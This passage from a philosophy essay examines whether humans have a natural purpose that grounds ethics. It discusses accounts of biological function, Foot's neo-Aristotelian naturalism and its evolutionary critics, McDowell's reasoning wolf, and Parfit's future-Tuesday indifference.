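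This account gives a materialist much of what Aristotle wanted from natural ends. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for, because earlier sperm did it. Likewise, a malformed heart that can't pump is still for pumping, so it has failed at something. Useful accidents don't count as functions. Doctors can diagnose disease from the sound of a heart, but that isn't why people have hearts. The account also avoids the medieval puzzle about how an end that doesn't exist yet can bring anything about, because the pumping that explains a newborn's heart happened in the newborn's ancestors.

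Biologists can sometimes test claims about selected effects. Many male crickets and katydids give their mates a parcel of food, which might nourish the offspring or just make mating last longer. The biologist Darryl Gwynne traced the parcel's origins through the insects' family tree and compared the size of parcels with the amount of sperm males transferred. For most crickets, the parcel turned out to be for prolonging mating.

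If Wright and Millikan are right, a materialist can accept that some things have natural ends, since ends of this kind depend on ordinary causes and are not among nature's basic features. The Aristotelian critics' claim that materialists must deny all natural ends would then be too strong.

Other philosophers leave out ancestors and explain functions by how an organism keeps itself going. The heart pumps oxygen-carrying blood round the body, including to its own muscle, which would die without it, so pumping helps to preserve the heart itself. On this self-maintenance account, functions depend on what the living animal needs, so even an animal with no ancestors could have a heart that is for pumping. This may suit Anna better than an account based on the animal's ancestors. Sperm are a harder case, because they do nothing to keep a male alive. To give sperm a function, defenders have to say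 that a series of generations, and not only a single animal, maintains itself.

Both accounts mainly concern organs and habits, whereas Anna wants to judge how a person chooses to live.

### Cats have four legs

The best-known modern attempt to extend such judgements to human choices is neo-Aristotelian naturalism, the view that moral goodness in humans is the same kind of goodness as health or sound functioning in other living things. Its leading defenders, Michael Thompson, Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, start from how people describe living things rather than how those things evolved.

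Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, examined the kind of sentence found in field guides and nature films, such as "The domestic cat has four legs". A film-maker might explain that the female bobcat has two to four cubs in spring. If the cubs on screen die of distemper, she can finish with another family without deceiving anyone, because her subject is the bobcat, not those particular bobcats.

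Thompson argued that such sentences aren't rough statistics. "The cat has four legs" doesn't mean that all cats, or even most, have four legs. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die long before breeding. Micah Lott, who defends Foot's theory, points out in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that the Asian elephant would still be a four-legged animal even if a disease destroyed the legs of every elephant now alive. The sentences also combine in a way that statistics don't. From "the cat has four legs" and "the cat eats meat", it follows that "the cat has four legs and eats meat". But if 60% of a town's households own a car and 60% own a dog, as few as 20% may own both.

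We might translate the sentence as "cats have four legs if nothing interferes". Thompson replied that we can't tell what counts as interference without already knowing how the animal lives. A bobcat cub starves if its mother leaves it alone and grows if she nurses it. Nobody thinks her nursing interferes with the cub's natural course, because bobcats nurse their young. Caterpillars, by contrast, feed themselves from the start.

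Thompson thought that nobody can recognise a living thing without relying on judgements of this kind. When a bacterium divides, it is reproducing, but when a cell in a child's leg divides, the child is growing. Someone who looked only at the chemistry of the dividing cell couldn't tell which was happening. They would also have to know what kind of life the cell belonged to, which Thompson called its life form. People can be wrong about a life form, as when they thought bats were blind, but they correct one such judgement by making another.

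These descriptions also supply a standard. If the cat has four legs and Tibbles has three, Tibbles has a defect, whatever anyone wants from cats. But Foot saw that not every departure from such a description is a defect. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but a bird without one can still feed, mate and raise chicks. A peacock with a drab tail, however, will struggle to attract a mate. So in *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot counted only the features that play a part in an organism's life, which for plants and non-human animals means a part in development, self-maintenance or reproduction.

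### From roots to the will

Foot then applied the same pattern of judgement to human choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), in its August 2026 revision, and Millum describe her reasoning, which we can put in five steps:

1. We judge an oak's roots or an owl's eyesight by the part it plays in the life of oaks or owls.
2. Human beings live by acting for reasons. Other animals go for good things that they see, but human beings go for "what they see as good".
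3. The ability to choose well therefore plays a part in human life, as roots do in the life of an oak.
4. Humans depend on one another and need some way of getting others to do things for them, such as promising.
5. So a person who doesn't treat a promise as a reason to act has a defect of the will, as an owl that can't see in the dark has a defect of sight.

On this view, the heir's will was defective when he stopped paying for his brother's care. He can't defend himself by pointing out that he got better wine. Swiftness is good in a deer even if the swiftest deer runs into the hunter's trap. We blame the heir and not the owl because vices, unlike most natural defects, are failures in how a person responds to reasons.

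This is a better argument than comparing the heir with an oak, because it gives a reason to count keeping promises among the things human beings need. It also fits Geach's observation that "good" usually takes its standard from the noun that follows it. But step 4 shows only that people need promising to be common. A society can survive some cheats, so Foot also needs the claim that the cheats are defective members of it. The comparison with deer may not support that claim, because swiftness usually benefits the deer that has it, while honesty may benefit others and leave the honest person worse off.

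Foot denied that good choices are simply those that help people survive and reproduce. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them is not necessarily one, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". On this view, a celibate nurse need not be defective. But it also follows that we can't determine what a good human life contains from development, self-maintenance and reproduction alone.

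Hursthouse gave a fuller list in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, she thought we judge social animals by how well they are equipped for four ends:

- their own survival;
- the continuance of their species;
- freedom from pain, and the pleasures characteristic of their kind;
- the good functioning of their social group.

A wolf that eats its share of the kill but never joins the hunt fails by the last of these four ends. Human beings can also ask what they have reason to do, and on Hursthouse's view they flourish when they judge this correctly and act on it, provided they still foster the four ends. The heir did well at surviving and enjoying himself but badly at supporting his family. Hursthouse's proviso also counts against the ideal of caring equally about everyone, presumably because parents who cared no more for their own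 children than for strangers would raise them badly.

The encyclopedia asks how much the four ends contribute to the theory, since the main standard seems to be what people have reason to do. Readers also disagree about what sort of theory this is. Jennifer Frey reads Hursthouse as giving an empirical account of human nature. Settegast (2019), in *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, suggests instead that the four ends describe the form that people's ethical reasoning already takes. If Frey is right, the theory must fit what biologists find, and they might find that cruelty to outsiders helps human groups function well. That discovery would threaten the theory less on Settegast's reading, but we would then have to look at how people reason to find the human good.

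### What elephant seals are for

Male elephant seals fight one another for exclusive access to females, and some suffer serious injuries or die. William FitzPatrick used this example in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) to argue that natural functions are not about how well an animal's life goes.

Suppose ten peaceful bulls father two pups each, twenty in all. Of ten aggressive bulls, six die without fathering any, and the other four father ten each, forty in all. If the pups inherit their fathers' temperaments, aggression will spread, although it killed most of the bulls that had it. On the selected-effect account, the function of this aggression is to win mates, and a bull that avoids fights is defective even if he lives longer and suffers less.

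FitzPatrick gives the general argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. To say what a trait is for, we have to distinguish its function from effects that just happen to be useful. He thinks the only non-arbitrary way to do this is to look at which effects explain why the trait spread. Traits spread, roughly, when they pass on copies of the genes behind them better than rival traits do. Often they help the animal too, but its welfare makes no difference unless it affects how many copies get passed on. So if living things are organised towards anything, it is copying their genes, which has little to do with ethics. FitzPatrick allows that the result would be different if a benevolent designer had made living things with their good in view. This gives Aquinas an advantage over Anna, who is trying to manage without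 a designer.

A timid bull elephant seal seems defective on Foot's account too. "The bull elephant seal fights his rivals in the breeding season" sounds like a sentence from a nature film, and the fighting plays a part in reproduction. As Moosavi points out in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, the fights may even belong to a seal's flourishing in Foot's sense, which means living the life characteristic of its kind rather than living comfortably. This result is strange but not absurd, since we don't expect seals to be gentle.

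It would be much worse to reach the same conclusion about people. Suppose that men today are aggressive because their ancestors won mates by beating their rivals. On the selected-effect account, aggression would have that function in men too, and a gentle man would be defective in the way a timid bull is. Some critics think research has already produced results like this. Elijah Millgram cites work suggesting that people value dominance too much for justice of any kind. Chrisoula Andreou notes that sociobiologists have proposed functions for mothers' killing of infants of one sex, and Scott Woodcock argues that prejudice against outsiders may be among the most effective ways of protecting cooperative groups from cheats. Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi thinks that even if all of it were mistaken, better research would be extremely unlikely to match what we believe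 about justice and kindness. That seems right, because genes can spread whether or not the behavior they promote is fair.

### A little honesty

Millum argues that selection favours a mixture of virtue and vice. Deer with longer legs and less fat would be faster, but they would take longer to grow up or have smaller energy reserves. Selection therefore tends towards the speed at which the advantages most outweigh the disadvantages. Honesty also comes in degrees, since a person can be honest only with friends, or only when others would discover a lie. Millum expects selection to have produced a limited amount of honesty.

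He supports this with a simple model of cooperation, which we can illustrate with two farmers who share a field. If both work, each gets 3 sacks of grain, and if both shirk, each gets 1. If only one works, the worker gets nothing and the shirker gets 5. Suppose one farmer works in the first season and then copies whatever the other did the season before. Over ten seasons, a partner who always works will get 30 sacks. A partner who always shirks will get 5 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. So a farmer does better by being reliable with neighbours who will remember. But with a hard-working stranger who will leave after one season, shirking brings 5 sacks and working only 3. A farmer who always works will get nothing from partners who always shirk.

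If more grain means more surviving children, selection will favour people who keep their word to neighbours unless they can break it without being found out. Millum concludes that a human being who functions well in the evolutionary sense is neither entirely virtuous nor entirely vicious. If moral goodness were this kind of good functioning, we might have to criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to take advantage of the vulnerable. He considers that absurd and infers that "healthy" and "morally good" express different kinds of judgement.

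The heir's brother was too sick to retaliate, so by this standard the heir may have done nothing wrong. Selection can favour helping a brother because he carries many of the same genes, but this effect is weaker if he is too sick to have children. Anna can't use a standard that might approve of what the heir did.

Millum admits his model is very simplified. In real communities, people gossip, punish cheats and choose their partners, so honesty is advantageous more often than it is between two farmers. This might move the best mixture closer to virtue. It would still be remarkable if selection favoured keeping a promise to a dying man whose request nobody else heard, yet most people think such promises count.

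### Are life forms about the past?

In *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, Lott (2012) replied that an evolutionary account doesn't refute Foot's view and can't replace judgements about life forms. Foot had already distinguished claims about adaptations, which concern the history of a species, from claims about functions in her sense, which concern what a feature does in the lives of the animals that have it now. William Harvey didn't need to know how hearts had evolved when he argued in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood.

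FitzPatrick's main challenge was that without evolutionary history nobody can separate functions from lucky accidents. Lott answers with the example of a tiger whose facial markings remind a hunter of his mother, so the hunter doesn't shoot. The markings saved this tiger's life, but that isn't their function, because tigers don't characteristically survive that way. Sharp eyesight does have a function, because it helps tigers hunt, which is how they characteristically survive. Lott can draw this distinction by looking at how tigers live, without asking about their ancestors.

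I think this answers the challenge for ordinary cases, although harder ones remain. Stags' antlers, for example, might be for fighting other stags, defence against predators, or both. Millum complains that Foot and Thompson offer no serious account of how to settle such questions, while evolutionary biologists can at least run experiments. Foot's defenders could reply that naturalists can watch what stags do with their antlers, but watching may not reveal which uses matter. In doubtful cases, Millum would defer to the evolutionary account.

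Lott and John Hacker-Wright, another defender of Foot, also reply that human beings characteristically live by practical reason, whereas seals fight and mate as their instincts lead them. To know what is naturally good in a human life, we therefore have to know what good reasoning about action involves, and empirical science can't tell us that. Even if aggression evolved for winning mates, a man who recognised the reasons against it would be functioning well as a human being when he restrained himself.

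So Lott can explain why gentle men aren't defective, but his explanation depends on what men have reason to do, which Anna had hoped biology would tell her.

### Does the theory still need biology?

Moosavi presents this as a dilemma. If natural goodness means performing a selected function, it certainly belongs to nature, but it doesn't match morality. If natural goodness in human beings means whatever a person of good practical reason would approve, it probably does match morality, but it no longer obviously belongs to nature. She thinks Foot's defenders can best respond with an argument from continuity:

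1. The standards by which plants and animals do well or badly are part of nature.
2. If so, the standards of natural goodness for human beings are part of nature too, because they are of the same kind.
3. Moral standards are standards of natural goodness for human beings.
4. So moral standards are part of nature.

This argument requires oaks and seals to have a way of flourishing that is more than a convenient human description, though biologists need not discover that justice is a virtue. FitzPatrick's objection threatens premise 1, because if biologists can explain everything about seals by the spread of genes, there may be no such thing as a seal's flourishing.

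Lott and Hacker-Wright reply that biologists must already think in terms of life forms, or they would have no living things to explain. Moosavi objects that a science can begin with an everyday idea and later abandon it. Organic chemistry began as the study of compounds from living things, which chemists thought contained a special vital force. When they found that they could get the same compounds from non-living sources, they redefined their subject as the chemistry of carbon. People also naturally assume that a moving cart needs something to keep it moving, and Newton showed that it doesn't. Thompson may be right that nobody ordinarily recognises a bat without some idea of how bats live, but this doesn't show that the best science of bats will need the same idea.

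Lott also suggests that the concept of a gene depends on the concept of a life form. Moosavi thinks the answer depends on how biologists use the word "gene". If they define genes by how molecules copy themselves and help to build proteins, they may not need to mention a life form. Philosophers can't settle this question without studying the biology.

Moosavi is nevertheless optimistic about premise 1. Critics of Foot often rely on a gene-centred picture of evolution. Some biologists and philosophers have since challenged that picture, giving whole organisms a larger part in evolution. They point to how flexibly bodies develop and to inheritance that doesn't depend on changes in genes. If organisms are more than vehicles for genes in the best biological explanations, talk of an organism's own good may be scientifically respectable. Further argument would be needed to show that this good fits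 Thompson's account.

In later work, Moosavi defended Foot with a version of the self-maintenance account, on which functions serve the organism's flourishing. FitzPatrick notes that her account still leaves the details of human flourishing outside the scope of biology. If this defence succeeds, it would show that living things can do well or badly by standards that nobody invented, so Anna's comparison with the oak is more than a metaphor. But without those details, it wouldn't settle whether the heir lived badly, and Anna would still have to argue on other grounds that friendship and justice belong to the human good.

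The dispute was still unresolved when the encyclopedia revised its entry on Foot in August 2026. Tim Lewens had argued in 2020 that life forms are at most useful tools for empirical research, and Jennifer Lockhart and Lott defended them again in 2024. Foot's supporters also disagree about what they are defending. Lott thinks Foot's view is at least compatible with moral facts that can't be reduced to other facts, while Moosavi thinks it would lose its point if moral reasoning had to appeal to anything beyond the natural order. Lott's version is easier to defend against objections from biology, but a materialist has less reason to accept it.

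### Species without essences

Oderberg treated human beings and gold as alike in having an essence that makes each what it is. *Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014) explains why most philosophers of science reject the comparison. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, but an animal belongs to a species because of its ancestry, and no gene is both shared by all members of a species and absent from everything else. People who can't walk or never learn to speak are human because they have human parents.

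Variation also makes evolution possible. The American philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Aristotle's picture, in which every member of a species tends towards one proper form unless something interferes, has no place in evolutionary theory. A biologist studying a population of finches need not regard one beak length as correct and the others as failures. Anna may then wonder whether there is a correct way for humans to live.

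A few philosophers still defend hidden essences, and others want to stop talking about human nature. Kronfeldner and colleagues prefer more modest ideas of human nature, such as a description of what humans are typically like now. Psychologists might find such a description useful, but it would include envy and back pain as well as friendship, so it wouldn't give Anna a standard.

Neo-Aristotelians have answered in several ways. Hursthouse says that ethics concerns human beings as they have been for a few thousand years and may not remain for much longer. This seems reasonable, since a doctor can treat a broken leg without assuming an eternal human essence. But it implies that the human good could change if human beings did. Thompson says that people must already have the human life form in mind to think of themselves as breathing or in pain, and he leaves changes in species to empirical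 science. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this may be only folk biology. People also readily attribute essences to races, but that doesn't show that races have them. Martha Nussbaum openly builds her idea of human nature out of ethical judgements about which lives are fully human. Evolution therefore doesn't threaten her idea, but she can't use that idea as independent support for the same judgements.

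Differences between individuals also raise a problem. In 1942, E. J. Slijper described a goat born without front legs that learned to hop upright. Its hind legs and neck grew unusually large and its spine curved, rather like a kangaroo's. It lived for a year before dying in an unrelated accident. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, calls the goat Hopper and argues that Thompson's method misjudges it. If the standard is how goats live, Hopper's curved spine is one more defect. Yet Hopper couldn't have got about without it, so the spine was surely good for Hopper.

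Moosavi therefore proposes to base natural goodness on facts about the individual, including what would happen if it were different, rather than on generalisations about its species. This also helps with some critics' complaint that Nussbaum's list of central human capacities measures deaf people by a standard that deaf communities may reject.

Hopper's case doesn't support Ben's view, because the spine was good for the goat whether or not it wanted one. But the case makes Anna's argument harder. The heir could say that he, too, had adjusted successfully to an unusual life, with his cellar and his card table. To answer him, Anna would have to go beyond what human beings characteristically need and show that this man was worse off without close friends or an understanding of the world, even though he never missed them.

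## If humans have a natural purpose, why should anyone follow it?

Suppose Anna is right that human beings have a natural purpose, that friendship and justice are part of it, and that the heir fell short of it. He could agree that he is a poor specimen of humanity and still ask why that should matter to him when he has had such a pleasant life.

### Bred for food

In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people learning that other creatures were raising them for meat, and had perhaps bred the whole human race for that purpose. Nagel thought this discovery would not give anyone's life a meaning. People still wouldn't know what point the creatures' lives had. And although their role as food would matter to the creatures, it isn't clear why it should matter to the people themselves. Nagel was writing about meaning, but much the same holds for action. Someone who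 learned that he had been bred to be eaten would have a strong reason to escape and no reason to make himself better food.

Anna can answer that the breeders assigned this purpose for their own benefit, whereas a natural telos is a creature's own good. An acorn's end is to become an oak, not to feed pigs. Nagel noticed a similar difference between people who hope to serve God, who expect to share in God's glory, and chickens, which have no share in the glory of coq au vin. So the example shows that a purpose need not give its bearer a reason to follow it, but leaves open whether a natural telos does.

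Breeding can change a creature's nature, though. After enough generations, people might naturally turn plump and placid at thirty. On the selected-effect account, plumpness would be a function of human bodies, as pumping is a function of hearts. Anna would have to reject that account and insist that only what is good for people belongs to their telos. This answers the example, but it means she can't first discover the human telos and then conclude from it what is good for people.

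A living thing's natural standards can also give others no reason to want them met. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, point out that someone can coherently say that a batch of land mines is defective and should be. We can likewise know what a flourishing mosquito is and wish there were no mosquitoes. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* argues that neo-Aristotelians greatly exaggerate what such judgements about plants show about the nature of ethics. The harder case is a creature that, unlike a mosquito or a plant, can ask about its own reasons.

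### The wolf that asks why

The philosopher John McDowell described such a creature in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He wrote it before Foot published *Natural Goodness*, but Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, notes that its target is the book's basic position. Wolves hunt in packs. Suppose one wolf acquires reason and can imagine behaving in ways that don't come naturally to wolves, such as hanging back during the hunt and eating its share afterwards. It asks why it should join in.

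If a wolf could reason and asked why it should hunt with the others, telling it that wolves need to cooperate wouldn't answer the question. "Human beings have thirty-two teeth" is a true description of the species, but no individual can infer from it that she has thirty-two teeth. In the same way, "wolves need to hunt together" and "I am a wolf" don't entail "I need to hunt with the others". The wolf may eat well without hunting, as long as the others keep hunting. McDowell concluded that once a creature has reason, the nature of its species "abdicates" its authority over what the individual does. He didn't mean that the wolf will become selfish, since it can question its greed as easily as its loyalty.

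Moore (1903), in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, had asked a different question, whether what is natural is good. He agreed that even health, which is good, seems obviously so only because the word "health" already implies something good. If a scientist defines health as the normal state of an organism, it is an open question whether health in that sense is good, since the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was not normal. Foot and Thompson can accept this because they don't equate the natural with the normal. But someone can still ask them, "This would fulfil my nature, but is it good?" The same question applies to a metaphysical telos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore thought goodness was distinct from both natural and metaphysical properties.

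An open question proves less than Moore believed. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. Likewise, goodness may be the fulfilment of a thing's nature, as Oderberg holds. Moore's question shows only that Oderberg's claim isn't true by definition, so Oderberg needs an argument for it.

Even if Oderberg found a natural human purpose, people might not care about it. Carlsmith imagines that the highest value, built into reality, turns out to be the amount of helium in existence. Aliens who love helium take us through the proof. We follow every step and understand everything about helium, but still don't feel drawn to it. A few people might start making it because it is the right thing to do, without seeing the appeal. Carlsmith suspects that the case may be confused, because it assumes that people could fully understand why they should make helium and still not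 be at all drawn to making it.

A human telos is unlikely to be as foreign to us as helium, since most people already love their friends and dislike being ignorant. But the heir doesn't care about friendship. Anna can say that he would want it if he understood it properly, though that may be false. Or she can say that he has reason to seek it whether or not he could ever want it, which leaves her with little hope of persuading him. Ben can avoid this problem by saying that what people should do depends on what they would care about if they understood everything. But as Carlsmith points out, this implies that someone who would still love causing pain if they understood everything should go on causing it.

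### Acting for what seems good

One reply is that the heir can't ask his question from a neutral position, because he is already pursuing what seems good to him. Feser, following Aquinas, reasons roughly like this:

1. Everyone who acts pursues something that seems good to them.
2. What is really good for human beings is what fulfils their nature.
3. So people who understand this and reason well will pursue what fulfils their nature.

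On this view, the wolf that asks why it should hunt is asking what is good about hunting. It already cares about the good and lacks only information. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and is about to drink from a bottle that he doesn't know contains petrol. He will put the bottle down as soon as he learns what is in it, without needing a new desire.

It seems true that someone who saw nothing as good would have no use for an answer to the heir's question. But unlike the man with the petrol, the heir can say, when Anna tells him that claret and cards don't fulfil his nature, that he never supposed they did. He liked the taste and the company. Premise 1 gives him a reason to change course only if he also accepts premise 2, and Moore's question was whether he should accept it.

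### Reason as something that can go wrong

When the heir asks his question, he assumes that his reason can stand apart from his human nature and judge it. Foot replied that practical reason can itself be sound or defective in a human being, as eyesight can.

In an interview with Voorhoeve, *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot credited this approach to Warren Quinn, who had asked why anyone should value practical rationality so highly if despicable acts could be rational. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality, such as getting the most of what one wants, and then tried to show that even great self-sacrifice could be rational. Foot thought none had succeeded, and she reversed the order, requiring a theory of rationality to be consistent with morality. If she was right, the heir who sees no reason to pay for his brother's care is reasoning badly. And if he agrees that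 he has a conclusive reason to pay but asks why he should act on it, there is no further reason to give him.

Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot by separating two questions. If a woman asks why she should thank a friend, "because he helped you get your job" is a complete answer. Foot's account of human life addresses only the second question, which is why such help counts as a reason for gratitude. The woman can be right to thank him without having heard of the theory, just as someone can draw a valid inference without being able to prove it valid. So the heir should pay because his brother is sick and he promised. He doesn't have to care about being a good specimen, and Foot never claimed that he should, so the land mines example doesn't count against her.

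Hlobil and Nieswandt use the same distinction against McDowell. If the wolf wants a further reason to hunt before it will act on the reasons it has, it could then demand another reason for acting on that one, and so on for ever. It would be like the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story, who accepts the premises of a valid argument but keeps asking for an extra premise before he will accept its conclusion. But if the wolf only wants evidence that something is a reason, they see nothing wrong with pointing to facts about the lives of wolves. We may know that an inference is valid without knowing what makes it valid, and finding that out could take empirical research.

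This is a good defence of Foot against the charge that she tells people to be good specimens. But the heir can instead ask why the standard for sound human reasoning should also determine what he has reason to do, much as David Enoch has challenged constitutivists, who derive norms from what it is to act. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that what makes a fact a reason for an action is that reasoning from the fact to the action is a sound use of practical reason, and that human nature determines which uses are sound. They acknowledge that critics of naturalism in general will reject this. Foot's argument needs this claim most, and the distinction between the two questions doesn't establish it.

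### Reasoning lions

Levy (2009) argues in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* that human nature can't set the standard for practical reason. The deadly Marburg virus spreads by making people bleed, but its natural success gives us no reason to help it. So Foot has to say which kinds of natural goodness provide reasons. On Levy's reading, she says that only the goodness of the human will does. A consideration is a reason for human beings if recognising it as a reason plays the right part in how they live, as running fast does in the life of deer.

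Levy replies that human beings live in many ways. Geach had said that people need virtues as bees need stings, but only some honeybees need to sting, since workers defend the hive while drones have no stings. A human community can similarly get by with brave soldiers, timid clerks, and negotiators who bluff. Coyotes raise a worse problem, because different groups need not serve any common good. Some live among wolves in Yellowstone, some hunt farm animals, and others live off human scraps in Los Angeles, and it would be arbitrary to call only one of these ways correct. Levy argues that organised crime is likewise a way for humans to get on in the world.

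Levy then imagines animals that can reason. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the previous male's cubs so that the females will breed with him sooner. If lions could think about reasons, "male lions recognise a reason to kill cubs" would probably be a true description of how they live. Levy concludes that, on Foot's theory, they would then have such a reason, and a lion that acted on it would be virtuous. So would a gangster who recognised a reason to stab his enemies in the back. Moore quotes an ancient dialogue in which a speaker makes the opposite guess, that lions with human intelligence would stop eating one another and build temples. Neither guess is reliable about lions, but Levy's case still tests whether Foot's theory could rule out such a reason.

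Foot allowed for some of this variety. She told Voorhoeve that foxes living in cities may need less speed than other foxes, and that moral norms can vary with people's circumstances. But she thought the circumstances could not be too special. For example, a lack of fierceness might suit a predator in a zoo and still be a defect. She also thought all people need courage, because everyone faces danger and loss. This is a fair answer about the clerks, since they too will face losses, such as the deaths of their parents.

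The gangsters are harder to deal with. Hlobil and Nieswandt quote Anselm Müller's summary of Foot's view, that good reasons are those people must act on for a human society to do well. Gangs live off people who work and keep their word, so a society made up entirely of gangsters would do badly. Levy anticipates this reply and points out that lions would also do better if males stopped killing cubs. Yet Foot takes lions as they are, so it is unclear why she should judge human beings by how they would do best.

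Foot's defenders can answer, as Lott did about the elephant seals, that humans live by practical reason. But Hlobil and Nieswandt concede that nobody could pick out flourishing humans to study without already knowing a good deal about sound practical reasoning. They think people get this knowledge from their moral education, which probably has a very limited rational basis.

### People who reject morality

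This concession brings them close to McDowell, who never thought that the wolf would have only its desires left. In *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, Cadilha (2019) attributes to McDowell the view that moral reasons exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that a good upbringing enables people to see them. Someone with a bad upbringing may see no reason to return a dropped wallet, and showing him one might take something like a conversion rather than an argument. McDowell thinks people can examine their values only one part at a time, relying on the others, and never from outside all of them. Cadilha objects that this makes seeing moral reasons a matter of luck and provides no test of which upbringing is right. Hendley suggests that McDowell needs something like Foot's theory to reassure people that the reasons they have learned to see are real.

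Scott Woodcock poses a dilemma for Foot much like Moosavi's. Either natural norms will sometimes support immoral conduct, or Foot relies on a standard that doesn't come from nature. Jordan (2017) accepts that Foot has a standard that doesn't come from what is typical of the species, but denies that this is a weakness, because he thinks Foot wasn't trying to justify a particular view of human goodness. If he is right, Foot's theory is harder to refute, but Anna can't use it to prove anything to the heir.

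Some critics have asked whether a person who rejects morality could also deny being human. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock thinks that Foot's supporters can deal with the mutants and aliens, but that their replies make the Dragon case harder to answer. The Great Red Dragon is what a murderer in a Thomas Harris novel believes he is becoming. Suppose people know that they are human from within, not through biology, and each kind of creature has its own standards of reasoning. A murderer who sincerely believes that he is another kind of creature may then claim that human standards don't apply to him. The natural reply is that he is wrong because he has human parents. But then what he has reason to do depends on his ancestry, and like the wolf, he can ask why it should.

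### The extra premise

Anna can't conclude what the heir should do just from the claim that humans have a natural purpose. She also needs the premise that people have reason to do what fulfils human nature or, in Foot's version, what sound human reasoning would recommend. A description of human nature doesn't include this premise, even if it classes some people as flourishing and others as defective.

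Ben needs a premise of the same kind. The heir wants claret and a shop sells it, but he has a reason to go there only if people have reason to get what they want. Foot pressed this point with the example of a young smoker who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy then. Voorhoeve admitted he might want to say the smoker was failing to recognise something he should, and Foot asked where that "should" came from. It can't come from the smoker's desires. But if prudence can be a requirement of reason whatever people want, it is hard to see why justice can't be.

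Hume would not have called the smoker irrational, and he didn't need Ben's premise as long as he only described what moves people. But Ben said it would have been stupid of the heir to drink himself to death at thirty. If Ben meant only that the heir would have had less pleasure, the heir could dismiss this as easily as he dismisses his natural purpose. If Ben meant that the heir would have had a reason to stop, he was relying on a premise about reasons. Philosophers who think pain is bad simply because of how it feels also need such a premise to conclude that there is a reason to relieve it.

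These premises aren't equally easy to believe. Hardly anyone with a hand on a hot stove wonders whether the pain is a reason to move it, but many people who admit they fall short as human beings wonder why that should trouble them. Ben's premise is easy to accept when the heir wants a glass of claret, but much harder when someone who knows all the facts wants to hurt people. In that case, most of us would rather believe Anna's.

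## Can reason judge ultimate ends without a natural purpose?

Anna and Ben both need a premise about reasons. Many philosophers reject the Aristotelian critics' claim that only a natural purpose could make an ultimate value worth having, but still want to say that people can be wrong about their ends. Some think we can recognise good and bad reasons directly. Others judge ends by what a person would want with better information, by what acting at all involves, or by the person's own outlook.

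### Pain on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows all this beforehand, including that he is the one who will suffer and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

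Hume could find no fault with this preference, since it doesn't rest on a false belief. It also breaks no rule of decision theory, because the man can rank his options at any one time without circularity. Parfit still thought him irrational. The man can only explain why he prefers agony to mild pain by saying that the agony will come on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

Hume assumed that reasoning concerns only beliefs. Parfit replied that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational because nothing about its object is worth wanting. He added that people's reasons for acting are seldom their desires. People usually help a stranger because the stranger needs help, for example, and someone might read a book because it is witty.

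This leaves people free to want many things. Parfit thought it could not be irrational to love cold showers, hate the squeak of chalk, or enjoy a taste that disgusts everyone else, so he had no objection to the heir's claret. He even considered it an excellent whim to want there to be parsley on the moon, an example he took from Nagel.

Parfit used cases closer to ordinary life to answer the possible objection that our reactions to indifference to future Tuesdays are worth little because nobody has it. Most people care more about the near future than about the distant future. Imagine someone who cares equally about every day in the next year and half as much about every day after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit thought it might be defensible to care less about pain the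 further off it is, but not to halve one's concern after exactly a year.

He said the same about a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to victims a quarter of a mile further out. But he allowed that someone who cares about nobody else, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". So in 1984 Parfit would have judged the man with the one-mile limit irrational, but perhaps not the heir who let his own brother go without care.

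This suggests that the fault lies in drawing arbitrary lines rather than in wanting the wrong things. The philosopher Richard Chappell took this view of the Tuesday man in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), calling the preference ad hoc and a failure to treat like cases alike. Ben might accept that, since he already thinks preferences should fit together. But we can call the two pains like cases only if we have already judged that the day of the week is not worth caring about. The same problem arose with the drinker who insisted that having claret instead of sherry is different from having claret instead of port.

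Parfit also had an example with no arbitrary line in it. Someone wants to suffer great pain at some future time, even though he won't enjoy it, it won't ease his guilt, and he doesn't expect to learn from it. His desire is consistent, but most people would still think something was wrong with it. This example is better evidence for Parfit's view than the Tuesday case.

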